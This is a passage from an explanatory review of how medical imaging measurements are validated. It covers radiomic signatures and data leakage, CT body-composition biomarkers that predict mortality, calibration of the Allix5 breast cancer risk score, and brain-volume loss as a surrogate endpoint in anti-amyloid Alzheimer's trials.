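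A measurement called "tumour texture" may depend on the tumour's surroundings more than its name implies. Rostami, Guérendel and colleagues, in *Tumor morphology on CT radiomics*, found that radiomic measurements of tumours depended largely on where in the body the tumour was growing, and not on the type of cancer it had come from. A signature for "lung cancer biology" developed on tumours in several organs might therefore mostly distinguish the organs.

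Large networks have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of data and can take on new tasks without further training, detect bowel injuries on CT scans after accidents. Overall, the foundation models did as well as models built for this purpose. But when patients had injuries to other organs, such as the liver or spleen, the foundation models' specificity (the share of people without a bowel injury whom they correctly cleared) fell by 50 percentage points, compared with 12 for a group of purpose-built models. The foundation models were evidently detecting, in part, abdominal injury of any kind. This test is a useful complement to shuffling because it uses real patients with a condition other than the one the models are meant to detect.

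In *Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch (2026) compares radiomic formulas with foundation models on five tasks, using Aerts and colleagues' lung data for training. The tasks include predicting two-year survival, tumour volume and the patient's age. The volume and age tasks help test construct validity, because features that predict either one very well may predict survival for that reason.

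### Whether a score adds anything

A signature can predict well and still be useless to a doctor who already knows the tumour's size and stage. If a signature has a c-index of 0.64 only because it is correlated with tumour volume, combining it with volume will still give 0.64. Researchers therefore need to compare two models on new patients, one built from the information doctors already have and one that also includes the signature.

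The gains are often small. Doran (2021) tried to predict whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the counterpart of the c-index for a yes-or-no outcome. The AUC is the chance that a patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. It was 0.735 with clinical information, 0.673 with radiomic features and 0.764 with both, a gain of only 0.029 over clinical information alone. The results varied between rounds of testing with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the gain may well be due to chance.

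Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, collect similar cases. In a study of radiotherapy for prostate cancer, MRI features raised the c-index from 0.69 to 0.70. In advanced melanoma, CT features did not improve on a simpler clinical model for predicting who would benefit from immunotherapy. Many studies do not test for such an improvement. In one sample of articles from leading radiology journals, 44% made no comparison with any other kind of measurement.

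### How chance produces a signature

Welch and colleagues' signature was related to survival but had the wrong name. Other signatures are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a team calculates 1,000 features that have nothing to do with survival and tests each one at the usual 5% significance level. On average, about 50 will pass, but the number can be much lower or higher in any one study because many features are near-duplicates that pass or fail together. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) gives the example of two levels of smoothing that produce almost the same feature.

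Chance findings can look impressive when there are few patients. With 50 patients and 1,000 independent features unrelated to the outcome, the best feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.46 with the outcome. With 1,000 patients, that falls to about 0.11. Horvat and colleagues recommend roughly ten patients per feature for training, or 100 for a ten-feature model, plus another third as many for validation. But that rule is based only on the features in the final model. If the team chose those ten from 1,000, the search made chance findings much more likely.

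Testing on new patients is good protection against chance findings. Of the 50 features that passed by chance, only two or three should pass again in a second group. Yet 121 of the 149 studies (81%) in the sample that Pozzi and colleagues cite had no external validation. When researchers do carry it out, performance often falls. One model for predicting where head and neck cancer would return after a second course of radiotherapy had a balanced accuracy of 84.5% in the original study and 70% in an independent group. Adjusting its cut-off raised the latter to 78%.

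External validation does not protect against a wrong name, however. Welch and colleagues' signature passed it, because large tumours are dangerous in every hospital.

#### Leakage from the test patients

Researchers with only one set of patients usually train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. This works only if the test patients have no influence on the model, a problem known as data leakage when they do. Suppose a team has 100 patients, picks the 20 features most strongly related to survival in all 100, and only then divides the patients into 70 for training and 30 for testing. The 30 test patients have already influenced the choice of features, so chance patterns among them will seem to confirm the model.

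Pozzi and colleagues describe experiments on ten public radiomics datasets in which choosing features before dividing the patients into training and test groups raised the AUC by up to 0.15. Oversampling can also cause leakage. When researchers have too few patients with a particular disease, they sometimes create artificial ones by copying or blending real ones. If they do this before dividing the data, some test patients will have near-copies in the training group. In one set of experiments, this raised the AUC by up to 0.34 and produced values as high as 0.90 on random data, where a test without leakage would give about 0.5. Harmonizing all the patients' data before dividing it can cause leakage too.

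In principle, a team can easily avoid leakage by setting the test patients aside first and running every step that learns from data, including the choice of features, on the training patients only. But readers often cannot tell whether a team did this without seeing its code, and only 20 of 257 radiomics studies in leading journals shared theirs.

#### Small studies and missing failures

Even without leakage, a small test group gives an unreliable result. *Noninvasive H3 K27M screening in pediatric diffuse midline glioma using radiomics* (2026) tried to detect a mutation in childhood brain tumours from MRI scans. The researchers randomly split the patients into training and test groups 100 times, training and testing a model each time. Accuracy averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so one split could easily give 0.86 and another 0.46. Test groups of about six patients would produce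 that much variation by chance. The researchers reported the average of all 100 splits, but a team that tried only one could have reported either success or failure.

Such small samples are common. Pozzi and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 116 radiomics studies published in seven leading journals in 2023. By a standard set of criteria, only 10.3% of the studies had enough patients to train their models, and the median shortfall was 268 patients.

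Journals also publish very few failures. Only one of the 149 articles in the sample reported a negative result, which cannot be a fair picture of the research. Even if every signature worked and every study had a 90% chance of detecting it, about 15 of the 149 should have failed. Some teams probably never submit their failures. Others may change the features, filters or type of model until something works, which is easy in radiomics because so many combinations are defensible. Pozzi and colleagues recommend running all the reasonable combinations and reporting the whole range of results.

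They also recommend Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. In psychology, the first hypothesis turned out to be right in 96% of standard papers but only 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### The best evidence for radiomic signatures

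Pozzi and colleagues found about 19,000 publications on radiomics in a May 2026 search, but they know of virtually no radiomic tools in routine clinical use. Two years earlier, Horvat and colleagues had found fewer than 20 published studies that used data from clinical trials, and none that had prospectively used radiomics to help doctors make decisions.

But some of the evidence is good. Zhong and colleagues also repeated 53 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many radiomics studies. They rated the evidence as convincing for three associations, highly suggestive for seven and weak for the other 43. A broader review of AI in cancer imaging rated about a third of its combined estimates as moderate certainty. So most published signatures are probably unproven, though probably not all of them are false.

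Kidney tumours are a promising case because the score only has to distinguish two diagnoses that a pathologist can confirm, which makes construct validity less of a problem than it is for "heterogeneity". Doctors often cannot tell from a CT scan whether a solid kidney tumour is benign, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. *CT-Based Radiomics in the Characterization of Solid Renal Tumors* (Tsili, 2026) reviewed 47 studies with 11,999 patients and found a median AUC of 0.83 for separating benign tumours from cancer and 0.90 for separating the most common type of kidney cancer from other types. Chance, leakage and selective publication could have inflated these figures, and Tsili calls for prospective studies at several hospitals before doctors rely on them.

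*Deep Radiomics Framework Predicts Distant Metastasis Using Pretreatment CT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reported on a model that predicts which head and neck cancers will spread to other parts of the body. *Lung Cancer* (The ASCO Post, October 2026) covered a foundation model that predicts from CT scans which patients will develop lung inflammation during immunotherapy. Larger tumours are more likely to spread, so the first model has to predict spread better than tumour size does. People who already have scarred lungs are more likely to develop inflammation, so the second has to predict it better than a radiologist who looks for scarring.

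Defenders of radiomics also argue that its link to biology has held up. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a review of 18 cancers, describes the link between image features and tumour genetics as validated in several of them. That may be true, but such a link needs the same controls as a link to survival, because a mutation that makes tumours grow faster would correlate with every feature that tracks tumour size. Horvat and colleagues note that no signature for a tumour's genes or molecules has become a clinical tool. They expect more success from measuring things that radiologists can already see or that have a known biological link to the outcome.

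The most common reply to the critics is that standardized features and larger datasets will solve the problems. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* reaches this conclusion after listing many criticisms, and recommends large public datasets that represent the patients doctors actually see. *Radiomics Quality Score 2.0* (2025) updates a widely used checklist to cover quality control, harmonization and whether researchers can explain a model's predictions. Across 1,574 publications, the median score on the original checklist was only 31% of the maximum, but scores had risen steadily. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they criticize are older than the current standards, and that much of the criticism comes from a small number of research groups.

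Neither larger datasets nor standard formulas would have prevented the mistake that Welch and colleagues uncovered, although larger datasets protect well against chance findings and standard formulas let one team test another's signature. Selecting features for stability could even make the mistake more likely, because measurements of a tumour's size vary less between scanners than measurements of its texture. To guard against this, Bianchini and colleagues also shuffled their phantom images and classed a feature as uninformative about texture if its values barely changed.

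Researchers can use a large dataset to separate texture from size. With 3,346 patients, they could sort the tumours by volume into ten groups of more than 300 each and test whether texture predicts survival among tumours of nearly the same size. In one of the older head and neck datasets, which has 137 patients, each group would have about 14.

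## Checking a measurement against later illness and death

Researchers also use survival to test measurements with a clearer meaning than tumour texture, such as the amount of calcium in an artery. If muscle density reflects health, people with low values should fall ill or die sooner on average, and researchers can check this even if nobody knows exactly how dense a person's muscle should look on a scan. Opportunistic CT screening suits this test well, because hospitals hold many thousands of old scans and records of what later happened to the patients.

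### Five measurements from a bowel cancer scan

In *Automated CT biomarkers for opportunistic prediction of future cardiovascular events and mortality* (2020), Pickhardt, Graffy and colleagues studied 9,223 generally healthy adults who had a CT scan to screen for bowel cancer at a Wisconsin hospital between 2004 and 2016. Their average age was 57. Over a median follow-up of 8.8 years, 1,831 of them (20%) died or had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, including 549 who died.

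The researchers compared five automated measurements with body-mass index (BMI) and the Framingham risk score, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking.

| Predictor | AUC for death within five years | Hazard ratio for death, riskiest quarter against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium in the aorta | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| Muscle density | 0.72 | 3.6 |
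| Framingham risk score | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| Ratio of deep to surface fat | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| Vertebral density | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| Liver density | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| Body-mass index | 0.50 | 1.4 |

The hazard is the death rate among people who are still alive. A hazard ratio compares this rate in two groups, so a ratio of 2 means that one group is dying twice as fast as the other. Although the ratio for aortic calcium was 4.5, most people in the quarter with the most calcium were still alive at the end of the study. If all the participants had similar follow-up, the ratio means that about 14% of that quarter died, compared with about 3% of everyone else.

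BMI seems no better than guessing, partly because the AUC understates how well a measurement predicts death when risk is higher at both ends of its range. The thinnest and the heaviest quarters both had a slightly higher risk of death.

The researchers had developed the software on other patients and settled on one value per tissue before this analysis. They therefore avoided one of the main problems of radiomics, which is searching through a thousand features for any that predict death. However, they had done some preliminary work on the same group of people. All the scans also came from one manufacturer's scanners, at one voltage and without contrast dye, so the study could not test whether the predictions hold when these conditions vary.

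One 52-year-old participant had a Framingham risk of 5%, which counts as low, but his scan showed heavy calcification, a fatty liver and a lot of deep fat. A model based on these three measurements estimated his five-year risk of a cardiovascular event at 40%. He had a heart attack three years after the scan and died at 64. His case illustrates what doctors hope to gain from the method, but it is weak evidence that the method works, since researchers can choose an example after they know the outcome.

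More recent work has extended the approach to other scans. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based coronary calcium quantification successfully identified patients who could benefit*, describes a program by Hagopian and colleagues that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. Its scores on CT scans from US Veterans Affairs hospitals predicted cardiovascular outcomes.

### What the scan adds to known risk factors

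A measurement's added value is how much it improves a prediction based on what doctors already know. In the study by Pickhardt and colleagues, the Framingham score alone had an AUC of 0.688 for death within five years, and adding aortic calcium raised it to 0.744. Adding the Framingham score to aortic calcium raised the AUC only from 0.743 to 0.744. The first comparison matters more to a doctor who already knows the patient's age and blood pressure.

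Age is the most obvious reason why a measurement might predict death without adding anything. Suppose that low muscle density is more common in older people but makes no difference to survival at any given age:

| Group | People | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, low muscle density | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Aged 50, normal muscle density | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Aged 70, low muscle density | 600 | 60 | 10% |
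| Aged 70, normal muscle density | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Of the 800 people with low density, 64 (8%) died, compared with 56 (4.7%) of the 1,200 with normal density. The risk of death was about 70% higher in the low-density group, but age accounts for all of the difference.

Pickhardt and colleagues found that adding age and sex to the CT measurements improved the predictions only slightly, which means that the measurements already contain most of the information about risk that age provides. This result does not show how much the measurements would add to a prediction based on age.

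Xu, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Body Composition in Lung Cancer Screening*, tested added value more strictly. They used scans of 20,768 people from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US trial of CT screening in heavy smokers. During follow-up, 865 of them developed lung cancer and 4,180 died. The researchers first predicted these outcomes from many known risk factors, including age, BMI, smoking, emphysema, calcium in the heart's arteries, diabetes and earlier heart disease. They then added automated measurements of muscle and of fat under the skin.

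They judged the improvement with a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the actual outcomes are under the two models and gives a chi-squared value. For one added measurement, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That threshold is somewhat higher when several measurements are added.

| Outcome | Chi-squared, men | Chi-squared, women |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 248.1 | 94.5 |
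| Death from cardiovascular disease | 69.9 | 16.6 |
| Death from lung cancer | 23.1 | 15.0 |
| New lung cancer | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The measurements significantly improved the prediction of all three kinds of death, but not of new lung cancer. A shortage of cases is unlikely to be the reason, because the trial had 865 new lung cancers, and the measurements helped to predict deaths from the disease, which were presumably fewer.

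RSNA's *AI Uses Lung CT Data to Predict Mortality Risk* (2023) reports that, without adjustment for other known risk factors, men with low muscle density had a higher rate of lung cancer. Those factors evidently accounted for most of the link.

Questionnaires record smoking imperfectly, so if low muscle density were mainly another sign of heavy smoking, it should have helped to predict new lung cancer too. The results better fit the idea that it reflects how well a person can survive illness. But software that measured some other sign of frailty instead of muscle density could have produced the same results.

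A second trial did not show the same split. *CT-based body composition and its change through time in relation to outcomes* (Bunk, Bennink and colleagues, 2026) used the same open-source program on 6,187 current and former smokers from a Dutch-Belgian screening trial. Over a median of 12.2 years, 256 developed lung cancer. In this trial, adding muscle and fat measurements did significantly improve the prediction of new lung cancer in both men and women.

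The most likely explanation is that Bunk and colleagues started with only age, current smoking and total past smoking as risk factors. Emphysema, for example, often makes people thinner and is associated with a higher risk of lung cancer. If the starting model leaves out emphysema, a fat measurement will seem to add information that a doctor could get from the lungs themselves. The populations differed too, so this explanation is not certain. Added value depends on what the starting model includes, and a study that starts with few risk factors will tend to overstate it.

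### Illness that changes the body before anyone notices

Illness can also cause both an unusual measurement and an early death. This is a particular problem in studies of ordinary hospital scans, because most of the patients had the scan for a medical reason.

In *Ratio of visceral-to-subcutaneous fat area improves long-term mortality prediction*, Liu, Kuchnia and colleagues (2025) studied 138,169 people who had an abdominal CT scan for any reason. Over a median of 5.6 years, 28,392 (21%) died. The people with hospital scans were evidently much sicker than the participants in the bowel cancer screening study, of whom only 6% died over a longer period despite being four years older on average.

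In this group, people with the least fat under the skin had a higher risk of death at nearly every age. Younger women with a lot of deep abdominal fat also had a higher risk, but in the oldest women the link reversed, and those with little deep fat died sooner. Cancer and other serious diseases, which become more common with age, make people lose fat, so the reversal does not show that deep fat protects old people. Liu, Kuchnia and colleagues mention cachexia, the severe wasting that often accompanies such diseases, as a probable reason for the high risk among people with little fat.

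One safeguard is to exclude people who died within a year or two of the scan and check whether the link remains. But a year or two may be too short. Soundappan (2026), in *Routine CT scans show steeper fat loss years before pancreatic cancer diagnosis*, reports that fat loss can appear on scans years before doctors find the tumour.

Bunk and colleagues' results on change over time are open to the same doubt. Most of their participants had at least four scans over about five years, and men who lost fat under the skin faster were more likely to get lung cancer. An undiagnosed tumour could have caused the loss. The researchers also counted follow-up from the day people joined the trial, before anyone could have known how their bodies would change over the next five years. The result therefore does not show how well a doctor could have predicted cancer at that point.

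Hidden illness makes a successful prediction weaker evidence that the measurement is accurate, because software could predict death by responding to any sign of illness, without measuring fat accurately. The prediction can still be useful, since a doctor may want to know about unexplained fat loss whatever its cause.

### Why prediction does not validate the scale

Even if age and illness played no part, a measurement that predicts death well could still be wrong. Suppose one program measures men's muscle area correctly and another reads every man's 30% too low. Both rank the men in the same order, so both can predict death equally well. But if a doctor treats anything under 180 square centimetres as abnormal, a man with 200 would be classed as abnormal by the second program, which would report 140.

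| Man | Correct program (cm²) | Program that reads 30% low (cm²) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 119 | Died after 3 years |
| B | 230 | 161 | Died after 6 years |
| C | 210 | 147 | Died after 8 years |
| D | 260 | 182 | Alive after 10 years |

Both programs put five of the six pairs in the right order, so both have a c-index of 0.83. But the correct program labels only man A as abnormal, while the other labels A, B and C.

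A program that reads too low could put many more people below a fixed cut-off. In Bunk and colleagues' study, men's muscle area at one level of the chest averaged 228 square centimetres, with a standard deviation of 29. If the values follow a bell curve, about 5% of these men have less than 180 square centimetres. If a program read 30% too low, about 84% would fall below that cut-off.

Hazard ratios do not reveal the error either. Researchers usually compare quarters of the population or express the ratio per standard deviation. The incorrect program puts the same men in the lowest quarter, and the standard deviation of its measurements is also 30% smaller, so the ratios stay the same.

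The error matters if someone puts one program's measurements into a risk formula based on another's. Bunk and colleagues found that the hazard of death in men rose by 20% for every 29 square centimetres less muscle. A program that measured 30% too low would report about 68 square centimetres too little for an average man. A formula based on correct measurements would then overestimate his hazard by about 53%.

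The same limitation applies to checks against known trends. *Deep learning reveals relationships between muscle and adipose tissue* (Chaudhari, 2026) reports that automated measurements reproduced the established loss of 5 to 10% of muscle per decade of age. This is reassuring because a program measuring something else would probably not have found the same rate. But if every measurement were off by the same 30%, the percentage loss would be unchanged, so this check would not detect the error.

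Outcomes therefore support a program's ranking of patients by risk, but not the number it gives each patient. To check that number, researchers still need a phantom or a trustworthy reference measurement.

#### Calibration

Some programs also convert measurements into a probability of illness or death. Researchers can check these probabilities directly. A risk score is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it puts at 10% risk have the event, about 20% of those at 20% risk do, and so on. A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for example if its estimates are all twice the true risk.

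However, good calibration does not validate the measurements behind the score. If researchers build a risk formula with the program that reads muscle 30% too low, the formula will give each square centimetre more weight, and its probabilities will be as accurate as if the program measured muscle correctly.

Calibration can also fail when a score is used in a new population. *A generalized health index* combines measurements of muscle, bone and blood vessels from chest scans. In one group of patients, 79% of those it classed as high-risk died, compared with 47% in the National Lung Screening Trial. In both populations, high-risk patients were several times more likely to die than the others. Differences in the length of follow-up may explain part of the gap, but a doctor who quoted the 79% figure to patients like those in the trial would frighten them unnecessarily.

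### Risk scores for scans that look normal

For some scores, outcomes are the main test because no person could produce the number by any method. One example is "biological age", an estimate of how old a person's body seems on a CT scan. RSNA's *With CT Imaging Biomarkers, Age Really Is Just a Number* presents it as a way to identify people at high risk earlier. Another example is the output of Percival. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) reports that this model, trained on hundreds of thousands of CT scans, can predict future health risks without being told to look for a particular disease.

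These risk scores are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, so comparing them with outcomes tests their scale. The same comparison cannot test the scale of a muscle area measurement, because outcomes don't reveal the true area inside the patient.

Breast cancer is the best-documented example. Radiologists check a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of an existing tumour. Clairity's program Allix5 estimates the probability that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years, even if the radiologist sees nothing wrong. Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The main test covered 77,511 mammograms from 44,112 women at five centres that had contributed no training data.

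The AUC was 0.70, above the target of 0.64, which the company based on the published performance of traditional risk models. But some of the mammograms came from women who already had cancer, which doctors found within 90 days. When the researchers removed these 439 mammograms, the AUC fell to 0.66, which is a better guide to how well the program predicts future cancer.

The program's calibration changed more. The researchers sorted the mammograms into ten equal groups by predicted risk and estimated the share in each group that were followed by cancer, allowing for women with less than five years of records.

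| Group | Predicted, all women | Observed, all women | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| Fifth tenth | 1.99% | 2.54% | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| Ninth tenth | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| Highest tenth | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

The predictions are close to what happened when all women are included, but when women with current cancers are excluded, the program overestimates the risk in the highest group by about half. Many of the highest scores evidently came from tumours that were already visible. The FDA considered this acceptable because US guidelines typically recommend extra screening or other measures at a risk well below 5%, so a woman whose true risk is 6% would get similar advice if the program estimated it at 9%. The label warns that scores above 5%, and especially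 above 10%, may be much too high.

Calibration alone would be a poor test. The average five-year risk in the study was about 3.2%, and a program that gave every woman that figure would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless. Allix5 separates groups of women well. When current cancers were excluded, the tenth of women with the highest predicted risk had nine times the observed risk of the lowest tenth and accounted for about 22% of the cancers. Allix5 is much less informative about individuals, since about 94% of the women in the highest tenth did not get cancer within five years.

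Age explains little of this. Within each of three age groups, the AUC with current cancers excluded was 0.64 or 0.65, almost as high as in the whole study. The program could be predicting new tumours or finding small ones that the radiologist missed. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that such scores rise over time in women who later develop breast cancer and stay stable in others, which would fit either explanation. Researchers could learn more by testing the score only on women who had another clear mammogram two years later and got cancer after that.

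The results for smaller groups are less convincing. When current cancers were excluded, the AUC for Black women was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.66), so the program may not have reached its target for them. The analysis also failed to demonstrate acceptable calibration for Black, Asian and Hispanic women or for any of the three age groups. This does not prove that the predictions are wrong, because some of the groups were small and a large number of tests will produce some failures by chance. But small numbers are a weaker explanation for Black women, because the study included 28,761 of their mammograms.

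A risk score must also be repeatable. When the researchers replaced one image with another valid image of the same view from the same examination, the predicted risk changed by an average of about 0.4 percentage points. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the doctor Kenny Lin describing one such test, which classes women as average risk below 1.7% and high risk above 3%. A woman with a score of 2.8% could easily move into the high-risk group if the technician took an extra picture and the test used that one instead.

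The FDA (2025) authorised Allix5, which Clairity sells as Clairity Breast, in May 2025 and created a new category for software that predicts breast cancer from images. Manufacturers in this category must test both calibration and the ability to separate women who get cancer from those who do not, report results for important subgroups, and keep monitoring performance after the product goes on sale. A Boston hospital has since begun giving patients the score (AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports the first case). In November 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for a competing program, Mammo Risk, which is the first such product for 3D mammograms, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026).

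### Waiting years for an answer

A five-year prediction takes five years to check, and few manufacturers leave their software unchanged for that long. Researchers usually avoid the wait by running new software on old scans. Pickhardt and colleagues could report nearly nine years of follow-up when testing recently developed programs because the hospital had kept its scans. A manufacturer can test an updated version the same way.

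Old scans come from old machines, however, and newer machines could give different measurements. The Dutch-Belgian trial, for example, scanned its participants between 2004 and 2012. Allix5 accepts only two-dimensional mammograms from two models of machine, so its results do not show how well it would work on 3D images. To check measurements from a new type of image, researchers have to wait until enough patients have had such scans and enough years have passed.

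Medical treatment changes too. Suppose a score was well calibrated when 10% of high-risk patients had a heart attack within ten years, and better drugs then halve that rate. The score will still predict a 10% risk when the true risk is 5%. It may still rank patients correctly, so a hospital that monitored only the c-index would not notice the error. Monitoring calibration would reveal it, but only after several more years of outcomes.

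## Using a measurement to judge or guide treatment

A measurement that predicts illness can still mislead doctors about a treatment, because a drug may change the measurement without changing the illness. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs increased the risk of death. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

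### When a measurement can replace an outcome

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of an outcome that patients feel, such as disability or death. It can make a trial much shorter and smaller. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate requires. In words, his conditions are:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
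3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who did not.

Studies that only follow patients, such as those linking CT measurements to later deaths, can show that a surrogate predicts the outcome but cannot show that it meets the other three conditions.

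The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose untreated patients who lose 20 millilitres of brain volume typically decline by 2 points on a symptom scale. If a drug works only by slowing this loss, treated patients who lose 20 millilitres should also decline by 2 points. A decline of only 1 point would mean the drug has some other benefit not reflected in brain volume, while a decline of 3 would mean it does some harm not reflected there.

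A single trial can rarely prove this, so researchers also compare trials. They plot each drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome to see whether the two rise together. Even a close relationship may not hold for a new drug that works differently.

### Brain volume in Alzheimer's trials

Brain volume seemed a promising surrogate for Alzheimer's disease. Belder, Boche and colleagues (2024), in *Brain volume change following amyloid-beta immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease*, give typical yearly changes in people who are not taking the new drugs:

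| | Healthy, in their 70s | Mild cognitive impairment | Mild Alzheimer's dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain loss | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Hippocampal loss | 1% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Growth of the ventricles | 1.4 ml | 2.8 ml | 4.5 ml |

Because shrinkage speeds up as symptoms get worse, researchers expected an effective drug to slow it. Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Both modestly slowed decline in large trials. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab declined 27% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

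The patients' brains, however, shrank faster. Alves, Kalinowski and Ayton (2023), in *Accelerated Brain Volume Loss Caused by Anti–β-Amyloid Drugs*, combined 31 trials of drugs that act on amyloid. Compared with placebo, donanemab increased whole-brain volume loss by 4.6 millilitres, or 23% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.6 millilitres), and lecanemab increased it by 5.2 millilitres, or 36% (2.4 to 8.1 millilitres). Belder and colleagues give 4.1 millilitres for the main lecanemab trial and 6.7 millilitres for a larger donanemab trial that finished later. Alves and colleagues' lecanemab figure may be higher because they had no starting volumes for that trial and used volumes from another study.

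Random errors in the software are an unlikely explanation, since they mostly average out over hundreds of patients. The volume measurements were probably accurate, but a regulator who relied on them would have concluded that both drugs made the disease worse.

Lecanemab also appears to fail Prentice's last condition. According to Alzforum's *Is the 'Atrophy' of Immunotherapy Just the Dismantling of Plaque 'Suburbia'?*, the neurologist Nick Fox calculated that people on lecanemab declined less than people on placebo whose cortex had shrunk by the same amount.

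Brain volume may still be useful for judging drugs that don't remove amyloid. *Consistency between Treatment Effects on Clinical and Brain Atrophy Outcomes*, a comparison of Alzheimer's trials by Belder and colleagues, found that extra volume loss went with worse outcomes in other drug classes, but that amyloid-removing treatments did not follow this pattern.

Researchers might have been less critical if brain volume had increased instead of shrinking. Lon Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher quoted in Alzforum's *What About the Brain Shrinkage Seen with Aβ Removal?*, thinks "we would be celebrating increased MRI volume as neuroprotection".

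### Dying nerve cells or cleared plaque

Alves and colleagues suspect that the drugs speed up degeneration. Shrinkage in untreated patients mostly reflects the loss of nerve cells, and they argue that doctors should assume the same of treated patients until someone shows otherwise. They also found that the ventricles grew more in trials where more patients had ARIA (correlation 0.86), a side effect that appears on MRI as swelling or small bleeds. If the extra growth continued at the same rate, people with mild cognitive impairment would reach the ventricle size typical of Alzheimer's dementia after 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

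Belder and colleagues, including Fox, instead call the extra loss "amyloid-removal-related pseudo-atrophy". They think the brain shrinks because the drugs remove plaques, along with the swollen nerve fibres, immune cells and fluid around them. Antibodies that failed to clear amyloid, such as solanezumab, caused no extra shrinkage. The hippocampus, which normally shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, shrank slightly less on lecanemab and donanemab than on placebo. Neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerve fibres release, mostly stayed stable or fell during treatment. With donanemab, it was higher than on placebo at 24 weeks but lower at 52 and 76 weeks.

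Brains can also shrink without losing cells. In comments on Alzforum, Fox notes that kidney dialysis can reversibly change brain volume by about 3% within hours. This change is several times the extra volume loss in the amyloid trials.

#### Is there enough plaque?

The two sides disagree most sharply about how much space plaques occupy. The brain of someone with Alzheimer's disease contains about 6.5 milligrams of amyloid. *Evaluating clinical meaningfulness of anti-β-amyloid therapies* puts its volume at 0.0048 millilitres, about a thousandth of the extra loss. But under a microscope, plaques cover about 6 to 8% of the cortex, which Belder and colleagues convert to 2 to 3% of the whole brain. In a brain of 1,000 millilitres, that would be 20 to 30 millilitres, several times the extra loss.

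Both figures can be right, because amyloid is spread thinly through a plaque. The first underestimates the loss from clearing plaques, since it leaves out everything else that disappears with the amyloid. The second is probably an overestimate, since some of the tissue within a plaque is likely to survive. Clearing plaques could therefore explain the measured loss, but only if a substantial part of the material surrounding the amyloid goes too.

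The timing fits less well. In a donanemab trial, patients had lost about 75% of their plaque by week 24, but the extra shrinkage did not appear until week 52. Belder and colleagues suggest that the immune cells around the plaques may take longer to disappear than the plaques do.

Verubecestat, a pill that blocks an enzyme needed to make amyloid, complicates both explanations. It caused an extra loss of 4.8 millilitres while removing very little plaque, so clearing plaques cannot be the only way these drugs shrink the brain. The loss appeared within 13 weeks and then stopped, which is unlike ordinary degeneration. That early stop also illustrates why Fox objects to projecting the extra loss years into the future.

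### What newer studies found

The most detailed evidence concerns gantenerumab, an antibody that cleared much of the amyloid but did not significantly slow decline. In *Volume change with gantenerumab*, Tonietto, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 1,548 people from two trials. Some of the researchers work for Roche, which developed the drug, and Belder and Fox also took part.

After 116 weeks, people on gantenerumab had lost about 0.5% more of their cortex than people on placebo, whether or not they had developed ARIA. Those with ARIA had larger ventricles, but the fluid around the outside of their brains had expanded less, and the total amount of fluid was about the same. ARIA therefore seems to shift fluid from around the brain to the ventricles. This weakens the argument that ARIA destroys tissue, because ventricles can enlarge without the brain shrinking.

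The extra shrinkage was greatest in the regions that lost the most amyloid (correlation 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.95), which supports the plaque explanation. But white matter, which contains little amyloid, shrank by an extra 0.44% in people without ARIA, almost as much as the cortex. The cerebellum, which also has little amyloid, shrank less than on placebo. Tonietto and colleagues conclude that something besides the local removal of plaques must be involved.

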